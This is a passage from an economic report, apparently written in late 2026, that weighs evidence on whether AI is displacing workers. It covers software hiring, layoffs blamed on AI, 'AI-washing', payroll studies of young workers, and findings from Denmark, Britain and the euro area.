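*State of the tech job market* (Rachitsky, 2026) is less encouraging, finding that demand for engineers "has stalled" and that most of the growth in technology jobs is outside software. The November analysis uses job openings at more than 9,000 technology companies worldwide and American data on people changing jobs. The two accounts may differ because many programmers work for banks, shops and other employers that are not technology companies. Neither shows the collapse that would follow if most software projects suddenly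 needed very few people.

AI is also only one possible reason for the weak demand. Technology companies hired heavily in 2021 and 2022, when people were spending more time online, and some later found they had too many staff. The Federal Reserve raised interest rates from near zero in March 2022 to above 5% in 2023. Higher rates hurt young software companies especially, because they often borrow or raise money for years before they make a profit. Both changes began before ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, so AI can't have caused the start of the downturn.

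A change in tax law made programmers more expensive at about the same time. From 2022, American companies had to spread the deduction for domestic research, including most software development, over five years instead of taking it at once. A company that earned $1 million and spent all of it on programmers had made no profit, but it could deduct only $100,000 in the first year. It owed the 21% corporate tax on the other $900,000, which came to $189,000. Congress restored the immediate deduction in July 2025.

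These causes explain 2022 and 2023 better than they explain 2026. By 2026, most of the extra staff from the boom had had time to leave, interest rates had fallen from their peak, and the tax rule was gone. If nothing else was holding software hiring back, it should have recovered strongly. The rise in listings may be part of a recovery, but the stall Rachitsky describes suggests a weak one. AI is a plausible reason, although companies may also be spending money on AI hardware that they would once have spent on staff.

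As with call centres, offshoring doesn't explain the latest evidence well, because Rachitsky's figures cover job openings worldwide. He also finds that technology jobs are concentrating around San Francisco. The tax law gives companies another reason to keep the work at home, since they must still spread the deduction for foreign research over 15 years.

The gap between young and experienced developers is harder to interpret. AI can do many of the small, well-defined tasks that companies used to give beginners. But companies that stop hiring for any reason also shut out beginners first, since people who already have jobs can keep them. Comparing payroll records for young workers in different occupations is a better test than looking at the totals for software alone.

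### Fewer students

Enrolment in American computer science programmes fell in autumn 2026, which suggests that students expect fewer jobs in software. The people who chose other subjects have not lost jobs to AI. Someone who started a four-year degree that autumn would graduate in 2030, so her choice depends on what she, her parents and journalists think the job market will be like by then. The fall may also have other causes, since many graduate students in computer science come from abroad and need visas.

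The students could be wrong, as Hinton was about radiologists. If demand for software engineers recovers by 2030, there may be too few graduates to meet it, and those who took the degree will be able to ask for higher pay. But avoiding the degree may prove sensible if agents keep improving as fast as they have since 2024.

### Will cheaper software create more work for engineers?

Engineer's Codex argues that companies have long lists of improvements that were never worth an engineer's time. If fixing a small annoyance took a week, nobody fixed it. An engineer who can fix 10 or 20 of them in the same week may be well worth paying. The rewrites at Bun and GitHub are good examples, since neither would have happened before the cost of such work fell.

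Hinton accepted this argument about elasticity for health care. It may be stronger for software, since there is no obvious limit to how much software people could use. A dentist who would never have paid for her own booking system at the old price might commission one for a few hundred dollars. But demand has to grow as much as productivity to keep the same number of engineers employed. For rewrites like Bun's, where the saving was about 70-fold, companies would have to want about 70 times as many rewrites.

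A more serious objection is that agents may do the extra work themselves. Bun already has software that searches for bugs around the clock and sends them to Claude, which proposes fixes that people only review. More demand for fixes then means more computing, and it creates work for engineers only if somebody has to check the agents' work.

At Bun, checking does seem to be the bottleneck. Lockwood counted 1,277 open proposals from Bun's bot on 9 July and 2,475 on 27 July, an increase of about 67 a day. He presents this backlog as a reason to doubt the rewrite, but it also shows how agents could increase demand for experienced engineers, who can tell a good fix from a bad one. However, the backlog gives the company a strong reason to automate checking too, and copies of Claude already did most of the checking during the rewrite.

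The number of engineers companies need will therefore depend on how much of the job is work that agents can't yet check for themselves. If agents took over most of the reviewing and planning as well as the coding, leaving only a tenth of an engineer's hours, companies would need to find ten times as much software worth building to employ as many engineers.

For now, agents still need people for much of this. The newest models that Hong tried on Epoch AI's own work in November all fell short of what Epoch would accept from an employee. Rachitsky's figures offer some indirect support, since demand for product managers, who decide what a team should build, has held up better than demand for engineers. But demand for designers is at a record low, and they also make decisions that no test can check. Making such decisions may not be enough to protect a job if one person with an AI model can now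 make them for the whole team.

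## How many layoffs did employers blame on AI in 2026?

American employers blamed AI for 142,393 of the job cuts they announced between January and November 2026. That was 21% of all announced cuts and 2.6 times the 54,694 they blamed on AI in the same months of 2025, according to Human Resources Director's *AI job cuts near 21,000, the highest monthly total since May* (2026). The figures come from Challenger, Gray & Christmas, an outplacement firm that employers pay to help dismissed workers find new jobs.

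The firm's figures only record what employers said about their plans, though news reports often treat them as a count of jobs lost to AI. Some of those cuts may never happen, and the figures leave out jobs that companies stopped filling without announcing it. Even if all the reported cuts happened because of AI, they would make up less than 1% of American layoffs over the period.

### How the firm counts job cuts

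Challenger collects its figures from company announcements, press releases and filings with the financial regulator, according to Tech Jack Solutions (2026). Challenger also uses state labour departments' records of mass layoffs, according to CME Group (2026). For each announcement, the firm records the number of jobs and the reason the employer gave. It has tracked AI as a reason since 2023.

Announced job cuts can include closed vacancies and withdrawn hiring plans as well as dismissals. CME Group (2025) warns that the cuts may happen later or never. Some workers take early retirement or a voluntary buyout instead of being dismissed.

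Challenger, Gray & Christmas also seems to give each job cut a single reason. Its *Challenger Report May 2026* (2026) lists 24 reasons, from bankruptcy to avian flu, and the cuts under them add up exactly to the total. Suppose a chain of dental practices says it will cut 30 receptionists by 2029 because of AI booking software and a fall in patients. All 30 could count as AI cuts in the month of the announcement, before anyone has left and even if the fall in patients matters more.

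### From technology firms to consumer goods

Employers blamed AI for very few cuts in some months and for a large share in others. The March figure below comes from Trading Economics' *November US Job Cuts Remain Elevated*, and the others come from Challenger's monthly and running totals.

| Months of 2026 | Cuts blamed on AI | All announced cuts | AI share |
|---|---|---|---|
| January and February | 12,304 | 156,742 | 8% |
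| March | 15,341 | 60,620 | 25% |
| April | 21,490 | 83,387 | 26% |
| May | 38,579 | 97,006 | 40% |
| June and July | 24,999 | 79,278 | 32% |
| August and September | 7,423 | 96,162 | 8% |
| October | 1,265 | 43,994 | 3% |
| November | 20,992 | 75,321 | 28% |

A few large companies can dominate a month's total, so the figures depend heavily on when those companies announce layoffs. The seventeenfold increase between October and November therefore doesn't show that AI became that much better at replacing people.

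Technology companies led the layoffs in spring. In May they announced 38,242 cuts for all reasons, and financial technology companies announced another 5,731, mostly citing AI. By November, technology cuts had fallen to 6,949. Even if technology companies blamed all of those on AI, other industries accounted for at least 14,043 of the cuts blamed on AI that month, or about two-thirds.

Makers of consumer products announced 16,807 cuts in November, their highest monthly total since at least 2012, and insurers announced a record 5,711 (Blumenfeld, 2026, *Challenger Report*). Much of the November jump may come from one company, Procter & Gamble (P&G), an Ohio-based maker of household goods. The firm that publishes the report sometimes lists cuts under the state where a company has its headquarters, and Ohio's total was 14,410 higher than a year earlier. If about 14,000 of those cuts were P&G's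 and the firm listed them all under AI, all other US employers together accounted for only about 7,000 of November's AI cuts.

### Why did AI's share rise so much?

AI's share of announced cuts rose from 4.7% in January to November 2025 to 20.6% in the same months of 2026, a factor of 4.4. The number of cuts blamed on AI grew by a factor of only 2.6. The rest of the increase came from the fall in total cuts, from 1,170,821 to 692,510:

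(142,393 / 54,694) × (1,170,821 / 692,510) ≈ 2.60 × 1.69 ≈ 4.4

If the total had stayed at its 2025 level, AI's share would have been 12%.

Total cuts were unusually high in 2025 because of layoffs in the federal government. Challenger, Gray & Christmas' *Challenger Report December 2025* (2026) attributes 293,753 of that year's cuts to the Department of Government Efficiency, the Trump administration's cost-cutting programme, and another 20,976 to its effects on other organisations. Government cuts then fell by roughly 275,000, or 92%, to 23,794 in the first eleven months of 2026. This was nearly 60% of the fall in total cuts. Most of the rest came from retail and warehousing, which together had about 140,000 fewer cuts.

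With government layoffs excluded from both years, AI's share still rises from about 6% to 21%, so the end of the federal layoffs explains only part of the increase.

### How large is 142,393?

Most layoffs never appear in Challenger's figures because employers don't announce them publicly. Official surveys in recent years have found that American employers lay off or dismiss about 1.7 million people a month. At that rate, they would lay off or dismiss about 18.7 million people in eleven months, and the 142,393 cuts blamed on AI would be 0.8% of that total. Those cuts equal 0.09% of the roughly 159 million jobs in the country, or about one job in 1,100.

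Layoffs don't seem to have been higher than usual in 2026. Reuters' *US weekly jobless claims at 57-year lows amid low layoffs* (2026) reports that 189,000 people filed new claims for unemployment benefits in the last week of October. That number was unusually low, but it was still more than the number of people employers said would lose their jobs to AI in eleven months. By early December, weekly claims were down to 181,000, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *P&G and Allstate tie job cuts to AI* (2026).

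All the cuts in Challenger's count amount to less than 4% of layoffs. There is little reason to think that AI also caused 21% of the rest, which would have meant almost four million people losing their jobs to it. Technology companies use AI heavily and often announce their layoffs, whereas a restaurant that lets a waiter go after the summer does neither. Even if Challenger had missed four out of every five layoffs due to AI, the true number would be about 712,000, which is still less than 4% of layoffs.

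Effects can be large in one industry even when the national percentages are small. Technology companies announced 178,450 job cuts for all reasons through November, 16% more than a year earlier, while announced cuts fell in most industries.

### Four companies

Procter & Gamble said in November that it would cut the workforce that makes and ships its products by 20% to 30% by 2030, and named AI among its reasons. *Procter & Gamble to cut 20 to 30 percent of product supply* (2026), from the World Socialist Web Site, which campaigns against layoffs, describes a plan for "unattended operations", in which factories run some shifts without workers. This is factory work, whereas Hinton was talking about office work. Challenger has a separate category for automation, but employers cited it for only 1,353 cuts from January to May, compared with 87,714 for AI. Some of the cuts Challenger now files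 under AI might have gone under automation a few years ago.

P&G was also under pressure from tariffs, which had raised its costs, and in June 2025 it had announced 7,000 cuts to office jobs. *More Than 7,600 Workers Hit by Pre-Thanksgiving Layoff Announcements* (Puri, 2026) puts its planned reductions at 7,000, which may be the earlier plan. It is too soon to know whether the factories can run as P&G hopes. A 25% reduction over four years is about 7% a year, and P&G might achieve much of that by not replacing people who leave.

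The insurer Allstate cited AI as a factor in its job cuts. *11月AI裁员暴增16倍 非科技企业重组潮来临* (2026), an article on the Chinese financial news site 中财网, describes them as part of a programme to use AI to make the company more efficient. But November was American insurers' thirteenth month of job losses in a row, according to *Payrolls stall in November as insurers cut jobs* (Sellers, 2026). The Yale Budget Lab's Ryan Nunn told CFO Brew, in *‘AI-related’ layoffs may not be all they appear*, that hiring in finance and insurance had softened a little as companies adopted AI, but had also softened elsewhere. AI may be responsible for some of Allstate's cuts, but the industry figures can't confirm it.

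**Oracle**, a software and cloud computing company, cut 21,000 jobs in 2026 because of its increased investment in AI, according to The Irish Times (2026). One dismissed worker said that managers had pressed staff to use AI, and that staff were training "something that [would] ultimately replace us". Her explanation differs from the company's. Oracle has borrowed heavily to build data centres for AI, and if it needed the money it was spending on wages, it could have cut her job even if no AI could do it. By August she was in a legal dispute with Oracle, which did not respond to the newspaper's questions.

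**Block**, the payments company run by Jack Dorsey, made one of the most drastic cuts. In February 2026 it said it would go from more than 10,000 employees to just under 6,000. Dorsey said that the business was strong and that AI tools let much smaller teams do the work. Block's share price jumped. But the company had grown from fewer than 4,000 employees at the end of 2019 to more than 12,000 three years later, so the cut still left it with about 50% more employees than before the pandemic. If Block does well with 6,000 people, that could be because AI does the work of the others or because it never needed so many, and it would be hard to tell which from its later profits.

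### Do companies use AI as an excuse?

Critics call it "AI-washing" when a company blames AI for cuts it would have made anyway. Investors tend to prefer a company that is modernising to one that hired too many people or is losing customers. CBS News gives the extreme example of Allbirds, whose shares rose about 600% after it announced a move from shoes into AI.

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the University of Pennsylvania, advises people to read past the headline of a layoff announcement. He told Fortune (2026) that companies typically write "We expect that AI will cover this work" but are only hoping it will. The Commonwealth Bank of Australia's withdrawn call centre cuts fit his description. People can still lose their jobs because of such hopes, but these layoffs are poor evidence of what AI can do.

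Martha Gimbel, who runs the Yale Budget Lab, argued that the 2025 figures were implausible. Human Resources Director's *US firms accused of ‘AI‑washing’ job cuts* reports her view that a workforce doesn't adjust to a new technology within three years. Employers blamed AI for more than 54,000 job cuts in 2025 and tariffs for fewer than 8,000. In the first five months of 2026, they blamed tariffs for only 331. Tariffs raise costs immediately, so it is hard to believe that they led to so few layoffs. Companies may have been reluctant to criticise the president's policy.

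Gimbel's argument about speed is weaker for 2026, because AI has improved a lot and a single company can reorganise faster than an economy. The consultancy Oxford Economics made another sceptical argument in January, pointing out that AI accounted for only 4.5% of announced cuts in 2025. That argument is also weaker now, since the share has more than quadrupled, though partly because federal layoffs fell.

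Companies can also truthfully attribute layoffs to AI without having replaced anyone with it. Autodesk, a maker of design software, cut 1,350 jobs in 2025, about 9% of its staff, partly to move money into AI (Fortune (2025)). Andy Challenger, the outplacement firm's chief revenue officer, says that whether or not AI is replacing individual jobs, "the money for those roles is". These workers lost their jobs because of AI spending, not because AI does their work. Such cuts could happen even if the AI turned out to be useless, so they don't count as the job replacement Hinton predicted.

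The layoffs at Chegg, a homework-help company, are harder to classify. Fortune (2024) reports that Chegg cut staff after AI products undercut its business. Students could get from a chatbot the help they used to buy from Chegg, so AI took over some of the work even though Chegg wasn't using it.

### Cuts that employers don't announce

The count could also be too low. From January to May, the firm attributed 151,641 cuts, 38% of the total, to closings, restructuring or cost-cutting. These categories mostly describe what a company did rather than why. If an insurer closes a claims office because AI now handles the claims, the layoffs might be counted under closings. If AI was the real cause of a tenth of these cuts, the AI count for those months would rise by 17%.

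Hiring freezes are probably a bigger omission. In 2024, Fortune quoted a prediction that within three years employers would have "replaced you without making a big announcement". Customer service teams have often shrunk because employers didn't replace people who left. Challenger's figures exclude these vacant jobs unless the employer announces that it is closing them, which a dentist who doesn't replace a retiring receptionist won't do.

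Forkast (2026) reports that companies cite AI in their public announcements but rarely mention it in the explanations they give laid-off workers. One would expect this if companies were citing AI to appeal to investors, but a manager who really was replacing people with software might also prefer not to tell them so.

Legally required disclosures could give a better count, because a false statement to a government carries more risk than a vague one in a press release. Federal law requires most employers with at least 100 workers to give 60 days' notice of a mass layoff, but not to say whether AI was a cause. New York added a question about automation to its notice in March 2025, and employers who answer yes must name the technology. By early 2026 hardly any had answered yes, although some companies that filed notices had talked publicly about AI making their staff more productive. Either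 AI was rarely the direct cause, or companies saw no benefit in admitting it. Tech Jack Solutions (2026) also lists a Connecticut law on disclosing AI's effects on the workforce as one to watch.

New York still asks only about layoffs large enough to require a notice. In November 2025, Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill that would require large companies to report both the people they laid off and the jobs they left unfilled because of AI.

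## Do employment statistics show AI replacing workers?

Employment statistics for 2026 show no sign that AI is replacing American workers on a large scale. They do show that employers are hiring fewer young people for office jobs that AI can affect, but economists disagree about how much of that is due to AI. The statistics are too coarse to settle the question, since AI could have displaced several hundred thousand Americans in a year without it showing clearly in the data.

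### Little hiring and little unemployment

American payrolls shrank by 6,000 jobs in November 2026, although economists had expected them to grow by about 90,000. Yet unemployment fell to 4.0%, its lowest rate since January 2025, according to Brown (2026) in *U.S. economy surprisingly shed 6,000 jobs in November*. The rate fell because people left the labour force (everyone who has a job or is looking for one). The labour force shrank by about 178,000 in November and by a million over the year, as Rainey (2026) reports in *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%*.

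A single month's payroll figure means little, because the survey has a margin of error of more than 100,000 jobs. The government also revises its figures, and it cut its estimate of September's gain from 60,000 jobs to 3,000. Gould's *A weakening labor market* puts average growth over the three months to November at 47,000 jobs a month. Economists disagreed about the November report. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong" because most people who want a job have one, while Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" because few industries were hiring.

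Low unemployment doesn't rule out displacement. The unemployment rate generally counts only people who have no job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. A town with a labour force of 100 and five people unemployed has a rate of 5%. If one of the five gives up looking, the rate falls to about 4% (four out of 99), although nobody has found work. People who lose a job and take a worse one, such as a dentist's receptionist who is replaced by software and goes to work in a café, aren't counted as unemployed either.

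Unemployment rates for particular occupations can miss displacement too. Atkinson and Yamco, in *Young workers’ employment drops in occupations with high AI exposure*, note that the government's household survey lists unemployed people under their last occupation. If AI prevents a computer science graduate from getting a first programming job, and he last worked in a shop, the survey counts him as an unemployed shop worker.

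Weak hiring doesn't prove displacement either. Fewer immigrants are entering the United States, so the economy needs fewer new jobs to keep unemployment low. In November private employers added 6,000 jobs, and the overall fall in jobs came from government. *The AI layoff wave never arrived in 2026* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that Goldman Sachs expects this "low-hire, low-fire" market to last another year. Whatever its cause, such a market makes it hard for people without a job to find one.

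White-collar employment looks weaker than total employment. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) describes a November report in which two research groups, the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, count about 31.9 million white-collar jobs. That is 1.5 million fewer than there would be if growth had continued at its 2005–2019 pace. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs.

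The fall of 700,000 is a better guide than the 1.5 million, which depends on assuming that growth would otherwise have continued at its old rate for years. The researchers think the gap comes from reduced hiring rather than layoffs, but they accept that higher interest rates and the end of the pandemic hiring boom may explain part of it.

### Output, productivity and the labour share

The American economy grew at an annual rate of 4.3% in the third quarter, according to Axios's *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (November 2026). One would expect fast growth with little hiring if AI were doing more of the work, but some of the growth came from building data centres for AI, which raises output and employs builders and factory workers even if the AI never replaces anyone.

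Productivity, or output per hour worked, is a more direct test. If AI took over 2% of all hours worked and output stayed the same, productivity would rise by about 2% on top of its usual growth. The Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November that productivity was only 2.1% higher than a year earlier, at the low end of its range over the past two years. That is good evidence against replacement on that scale. It doesn't rule out a much smaller effect, because productivity growth often varies by half a percentage point for no obvious reason. Even if productivity did jump, the cause might be AI helping workers produce more rather than replacing them.

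The labour share is the part of national income that goes to workers as wages and benefits. When a company replaces employees with software, money that went to wages goes to its owners or software supplier instead, so widespread replacement should lower the labour share. It was 49.6% in the third quarter, and International Business Times' *Workers Are Getting Their Smallest Share of America's Growing Economy* (December 2026) reports that 2026 may be the first year below 50% since records began in 1929.

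Ordinary inflation can lower it too. Hourly wages rose by 3% in the year to November, while prices rose by 3.7%. If an hour of work also produces 2.1% more, the value of that output rises by almost 6%, and pay falls relative to it:

1.03 / (1.021 × 1.037) ≈ 0.973

That would be enough to lower the labour share from 51% to 49.6%. The calculation is rough because it applies consumer prices to everything businesses make, but it suggests that workers received none of the past year's productivity gain. AI may have weakened their bargaining position, but pay often lags behind when prices rise unexpectedly. The labour share had also been falling for decades before ChatGPT.

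### How researchers look for an effect

National employment totals combine AI's effects with those of everything else in the economy. Researchers therefore compare employment in occupations with high and low exposure to AI, before and after AI spread. A recession that hits both groups equally doesn't affect this comparison, and any remaining difference might be due to AI.

The method works only if employment in the two groups would have changed in the same way without AI. Accountants and roofers differ in more than their exposure to AI. For example, interest rates affect their employment differently, and only accountants can work from home. Comparing workers within the same firm helps. A bank that is losing customers may hire fewer analysts and fewer security guards, so if hiring falls only for analysts, the cause is more likely to be related to their work.

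Comparing firms that use AI with similar firms that don't would be better still, but most employment records don't show which firms use it.

### Young workers in American payroll records

*Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026), the best-known study of this kind, uses records from ADP, which runs payrolls for other employers. It follows the same group of firms from January 2021 to June 2026. Together, the firms had between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees in any month. The researchers sorted occupations into five equal groups, from least to most exposed, using ratings of how far language models could take over each occupation's tasks.

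They found no general displacement. Employment at these firms grew by about 6% between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, and by about 4% in the most exposed fifth of occupations.

The picture for people aged 22 to 25 is different. Their employment fell by about 11% in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10% in the other three. The exposed group is therefore 19% smaller than it would be if it had kept pace:

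(1 − 0.11) / (1 + 0.10) ≈ 0.81

Older workers in the same occupations show no comparable gap. Employment of workers aged 35 to 49 in the two fifths of occupations most exposed to AI was about 10% higher than in 2022.

The gap for young workers was 15% in July 2025, so about four-fifths of the 19% gap existed before 2026, the year Hinton was asked about. The first version of the study, published in August 2025, reported a gap of 13%, and a later version reported 16%. Those two figures came from a statistical model that adjusted for events at each firm, so they can't be compared directly with the 15% and 19%, which are simple differences without that adjustment.

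The rate at which young workers left or lost exposed jobs fell at least as much as it did in the least exposed jobs. The gap opened because employers hired fewer young workers into exposed jobs, much as call centres shrank mostly by not replacing people who left. Atkinson and Yamco, who work at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, found the same pattern in the government's household survey. People aged 20 to 24 were no more likely than before to go from an exposed job into unemployment, but newcomers to the labour force were less likely to find an exposed job in their first month of looking. Brynjolfsson and his co-authors do cite one study with hints of more layoffs among exposed graduates in California.

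The way people use AI also seems to matter. Anthropic publishes data on whether people ask Claude to do a task or to help them with it. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where Claude mostly does the task, but did not fall in the same way where Claude mostly helps. That decline shrinks steadily with age. The difference between the two groups of occupations is the study's best evidence that AI is involved, because there is no obvious reason why interest rates would reduce employment more in jobs where people delegate to Claude than in jobs where they consult it.

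But the ADP figures may exaggerate the national effect. Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared them with the American Community Survey, a large government survey, for 2022 to 2024. In ADP's records, young workers' employment in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI fell 13 percentage points behind that in the least exposed fifth. In the survey, the gap was about two points and could have been zero. The two sources agree closely for professional, information and financial services, where each shows a gap of more than 20 points. They differ most in education, health and public administration. Large firms and exposed occupations are overrepresented in ADP's sample, and some of the young people missing from it may be working for smaller employers.

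### Is AI to blame, or something else?

Hiring in these occupations could have fallen for reasons other than AI, including the higher interest rates and pandemic over-hiring that also hurt software jobs. Some young graduates had spent much of their education online and may have learned less. Remote work could also have made beginners harder to train.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested each of these explanations by adjusting for it. The table shows how far young workers' employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations had fallen behind that in the least exposed fifth by June 2026, at firms with records going back to 2018.

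| Adjustment | Gap for workers aged 22 to 25 |
|---|---|
| None | 18 points |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | 18 points |
| Whether the job can be done from home | 17 points |
| How often job adverts offer remote work | 15 points |
| Share of workers with degrees | 9 points |
| Interest rates, advertised remote work and degrees together | 8 points |

**Interest rates** explain little of the gap. The occupations that suffer most when rates rise, such as construction, tend to have low exposure to AI, and the gap kept widening after rates stabilised and began to fall. But the measure of sensitivity to rates comes from earlier rises, which mainly affected industries that make physical goods, so it may understate how much the 2022 increases hurt office work.

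Over-hiring explains part of the decline in young workers' employment. By mid-2020, their employment in the occupations most exposed to AI had risen by about 13 points relative to the least exposed, compared with 2018 and 2019. It has since fallen by about 30 points. The first 13 points of that fall had reversed the earlier rise by November 2022, so over-hiring alone doesn't explain the further 17-point drop. Leaving out technology firms and computer jobs barely changes the result, so the decline isn't confined to technology.

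Education is the most serious alternative explanation to AI. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves the gap, and what remains could be due to chance. If the pandemic damaged the education of recent graduates, employers might be hiring fewer of them for reasons unrelated to AI. But AI is also best at the kind of written, formal knowledge that universities teach, so exposed jobs and graduate jobs are largely the same. In the least exposed fifth of occupations, graduates make up no more than 35% of workers in any occupation. Adjusting for education may therefore also remove some of AI's effect.

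Among occupations that employ few graduates, those most exposed to AI also shrank, while those least exposed grew. Poor university teaching can't explain this difference, because it should matter little in these occupations.

Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York estimate in the bank's blog, Liberty Street Economics (2026), that remote work explains 64% of the recent rise in unemployment among young graduates. Managers find it harder to train beginners remotely, so they hire people who already know the job. The economists' main argument against AI as the cause is that youth unemployment began to rise before AI spread widely. They also compared younger with older workers while holding exposure to AI constant, according to The Daily Upside's *Don’t Blame AI for Youth Unemployment*.

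Average unemployment among graduates under 29 rose only slightly, from 3.1% in 2017–2019 to 3.7% in 2022–2025, according to FOX 4's *Blame this, not AI, for rising unemployment among young college graduates*. Remote work would account for about 0.4 points of that rise. The later average includes years when few employers used AI seriously, so it is weak evidence about 2026.

Bank tellers, filing clerks and receptionists are highly exposed to AI, but they mostly have to work on the premises. In the ADP records, young workers in jobs like these also fell behind those in less exposed jobs, and remote work can't be the direct cause there.

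The two sides also use different data. A study by Lambert and Schindler, based on online professional profiles and job adverts, found that the link between AI exposure and hiring weakens considerably after adjusting for remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues applied the same method as closely as they could to payroll records, and the link remained. British Progress' *How the WFH factor complicates the AI jobs story* reports that juniors' share of new hires has fallen 8 to 11 percentage points below its 2019 level in the United States, Britain, Canada and Australia. That makes a purely American cause less likely, but it doesn't separate the effects of AI and remote work, because both reached all four countries.

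Both explanations may be partly right, and they may reinforce each other. When a firm's staff work remotely, their work is already in documents and messages, which makes it easier to hand to AI.

Together, the checks make it likely that AI has reduced the hiring of young people in exposed jobs, though by less than 19%. AI is unlikely to have been the main cause of the decline in early 2023, because few firms had had time to change how they worked. It better explains 2025 and 2026, when the gap kept widening even though the effects of the boom should have faded. Brynjolfsson and colleagues call their results descriptive and do not estimate the size of AI's effect.

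### Studies that found little or no effect

The Yale Budget Lab, whose director doubted that AI could have caused many of the layoffs of 2025, tracks the mix of occupations in the American workforce. If AI were automating jobs on a large scale, the jobs most at risk should shrink as a share of employment. Brookings' *New data show no AI jobs apocalypse for now* summarises the lab's first report, which found that the mix stayed broadly stable in the 33 months after ChatGPT appeared. The latest update, from 14 October 2026, still found no connection between measures of AI use and employment or unemployment, according to EconoTimes' *Economists Test AI as Effects on Research Jobs Remain Unclear* (2026).

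This result is compatible with the payroll study, which also found no general displacement. In the ADP sample, people aged 22 to 25 in the two most exposed fifths of occupations held fewer than 6% of all jobs. If a fifth of those jobs disappeared, the overall mix of occupations would change by about one percentage point. A change that small is hard to detect because people also change occupations for many other reasons.

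A study of Danish workers comes closer to the ideal comparison because it records which employers adopted AI. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) surveyed 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces in late 2024. It covered 11 occupations exposed to AI, including software development, customer support and accountancy. It linked the workers' answers to official records of pay and hours, then compared workplaces that encouraged chatbot use with those that did not.

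They found no difference in total hours, and their estimates were precise enough to rule out an average effect of more than 2% in either direction. Using chatbots did not change workers' earnings, even for people who used them every day or said they saved more than an hour a day.

Employment of young workers declined in several exposed occupations in Denmark, as it did in the United States. But the decline was no worse at workplaces that had adopted chatbots. About 43% of workplaces encouraged chatbot use. Based on the estimates, adoption could have lowered the share of young workers at these workplaces by at most a third of a percentage point, which would lower the average across all workplaces by 0.14 points (0.43 × 0.33). The actual fall was about 0.6 points, so adoption could explain at most about a quarter of it.

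This is the strongest evidence against blaming AI, but it compares firms that adopted AI with firms that had not, so it would miss anything that affected both equally. Suppose an insurer without AI stops hiring trainees because it expects to buy AI next year. If its competitors that already use AI also stop hiring trainees, the study would show no difference between them. Humlum and Vestergaard mention such anticipatory freezes as a possible cause of the decline among young workers. A freeze like this would be due to AI in one sense, but it wouldn't show that AI can do the trainees' work.

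The Danish study is also limited by its age. Its records end in December 2024, when the longest software tasks that the best models could complete took a skilled person less than an hour. It studied chatbots that people consulted, so it can't show how agents affected employment in 2026.

Fairlie and Wu (2026), in *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates*, use much newer data. They examined unemployment among graduates aged 22 to 25 in June, July and August 2026, when that year's graduates were entering the job market. Unemployment in this group is always higher in summer, by nearly two percentage points, so they compared 2026 with the four previous summers. They found no jump in unemployment, and no significant rise compared with older graduates or with young people without degrees.

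They also counted graduates who wanted a job but weren't looking for one, whom the official rate leaves out. This added almost two percentage points to the unemployment rate, but the wider measure didn't rise significantly in 2026 either.

The comparison would miss damage done before 2026. Stanford's economic policy institute, SIEPR, puts new graduates' unemployment at 5.6% in early 2026, 1.6 percentage points higher than three years earlier, and thinks AI may be partly responsible. A gradual rise like that might not stand out as a jump in any one summer. Graduates who can't find a job in an occupation exposed to AI may also take a different one, in which case they would be missing from the exposed occupations in ADP's records without ever adding to unemployment.

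### Britain and the euro area

Online job adverts in Britain fell more in occupations more exposed to AI, according to *Canaries in the column* (Schlicht, 2026), a post on the Bank of England's staff blog. They fell by 15% in the most exposed of three groups of occupations, 10% in the middle group and 6% in the least exposed. Adverts for customer service work fell by 23% and those for administrative work by 22%.

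The relationship disappears when Schlicht compares whole industries, probably because each industry includes both exposed and unexposed jobs. A professional services firm, for example, may employ both accountants and building staff.

However, British employers had other reasons to hire less. They had hired too many people after the pandemic, the minimum wage rose, and the government changed employers' National Insurance contributions. The industries with the most exposed jobs, such as finance and IT, also moved furthest towards remote work. Schlicht concludes that it is too early to confidently attribute the decline to AI. An earlier post on the same blog, Bank Underground's *Generative AI* (2026), found a similar pattern in job adverts but described the wider economy as probably more important for youth unemployment.

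*A snapshot of entry-level hiring in the UK*, a government brief that uses LinkedIn data, reports that British hiring in April 2026 was 14% lower than a year before. Some of the steepest falls were in roles where AI has become more capable, but unlike in America, employers hired fewer people for those roles at every level of seniority. If AI mainly replaced beginners, hiring of experienced people should have fallen less. Either AI affects experienced workers in Britain too, or demand for the work has fallen.

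There is even less sign of displacement in the euro area. *Artificial Intelligence* (Lebastard and Sondermann, 2026), a post on the European Central Bank's blog, examined hiring and firing at 5,000 firms. Firms that used AI created and cut jobs at about the same rate as firms that didn't, according to eNCA's *AI not hitting European jobs for now*. Those that used it most were 4% more likely to hire, but AI may not be the cause, since growing companies are more likely to have money for both AI and new staff.

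LISER's *How AI reshapes skill demand in European firms* (2026) looked at more than 75 million vacancies in Belgium, France, Germany and Luxembourg. Adverts for occupations exposed to AI increased, but the data end in 2023 and cover only the first year after ChatGPT's release.

The ECB's economists are more concerned about the United States, where they expect AI's effects to appear earlier. Moder and Pommer (2026) conclude in *AI and the US labour market* that AI's effect on total employment has been small so far, but that evidence of harm to junior workers in highly exposed occupations is growing.

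### How large an effect could these methods miss?

Atkinson and Yamco calculated that if every young person missing from the jobs most exposed to AI had become unemployed, the national unemployment rate would have risen by only 0.1 percentage points between November 2022 and September 2025. The monthly rate often changes by that much.

The table shows roughly how much displacement each kind of evidence could miss, assuming about 159 million jobs and a labour force of about 170 million.

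| Evidence | Displacement it could hide | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly payrolls | More than 100,000 jobs in a month | The survey's margin of error |
| Unemployment rate | About 170,000 people, and more if they stop looking | This many people change the rate by 0.1 points |
| Productivity | About 800,000 jobs in a year | Replacing 0.5% of hours adds only half a point to growth |
| The Danish comparison, applied to the US | About 640,000 jobs | 2% of the hours in occupations that make up 20% of all hours |

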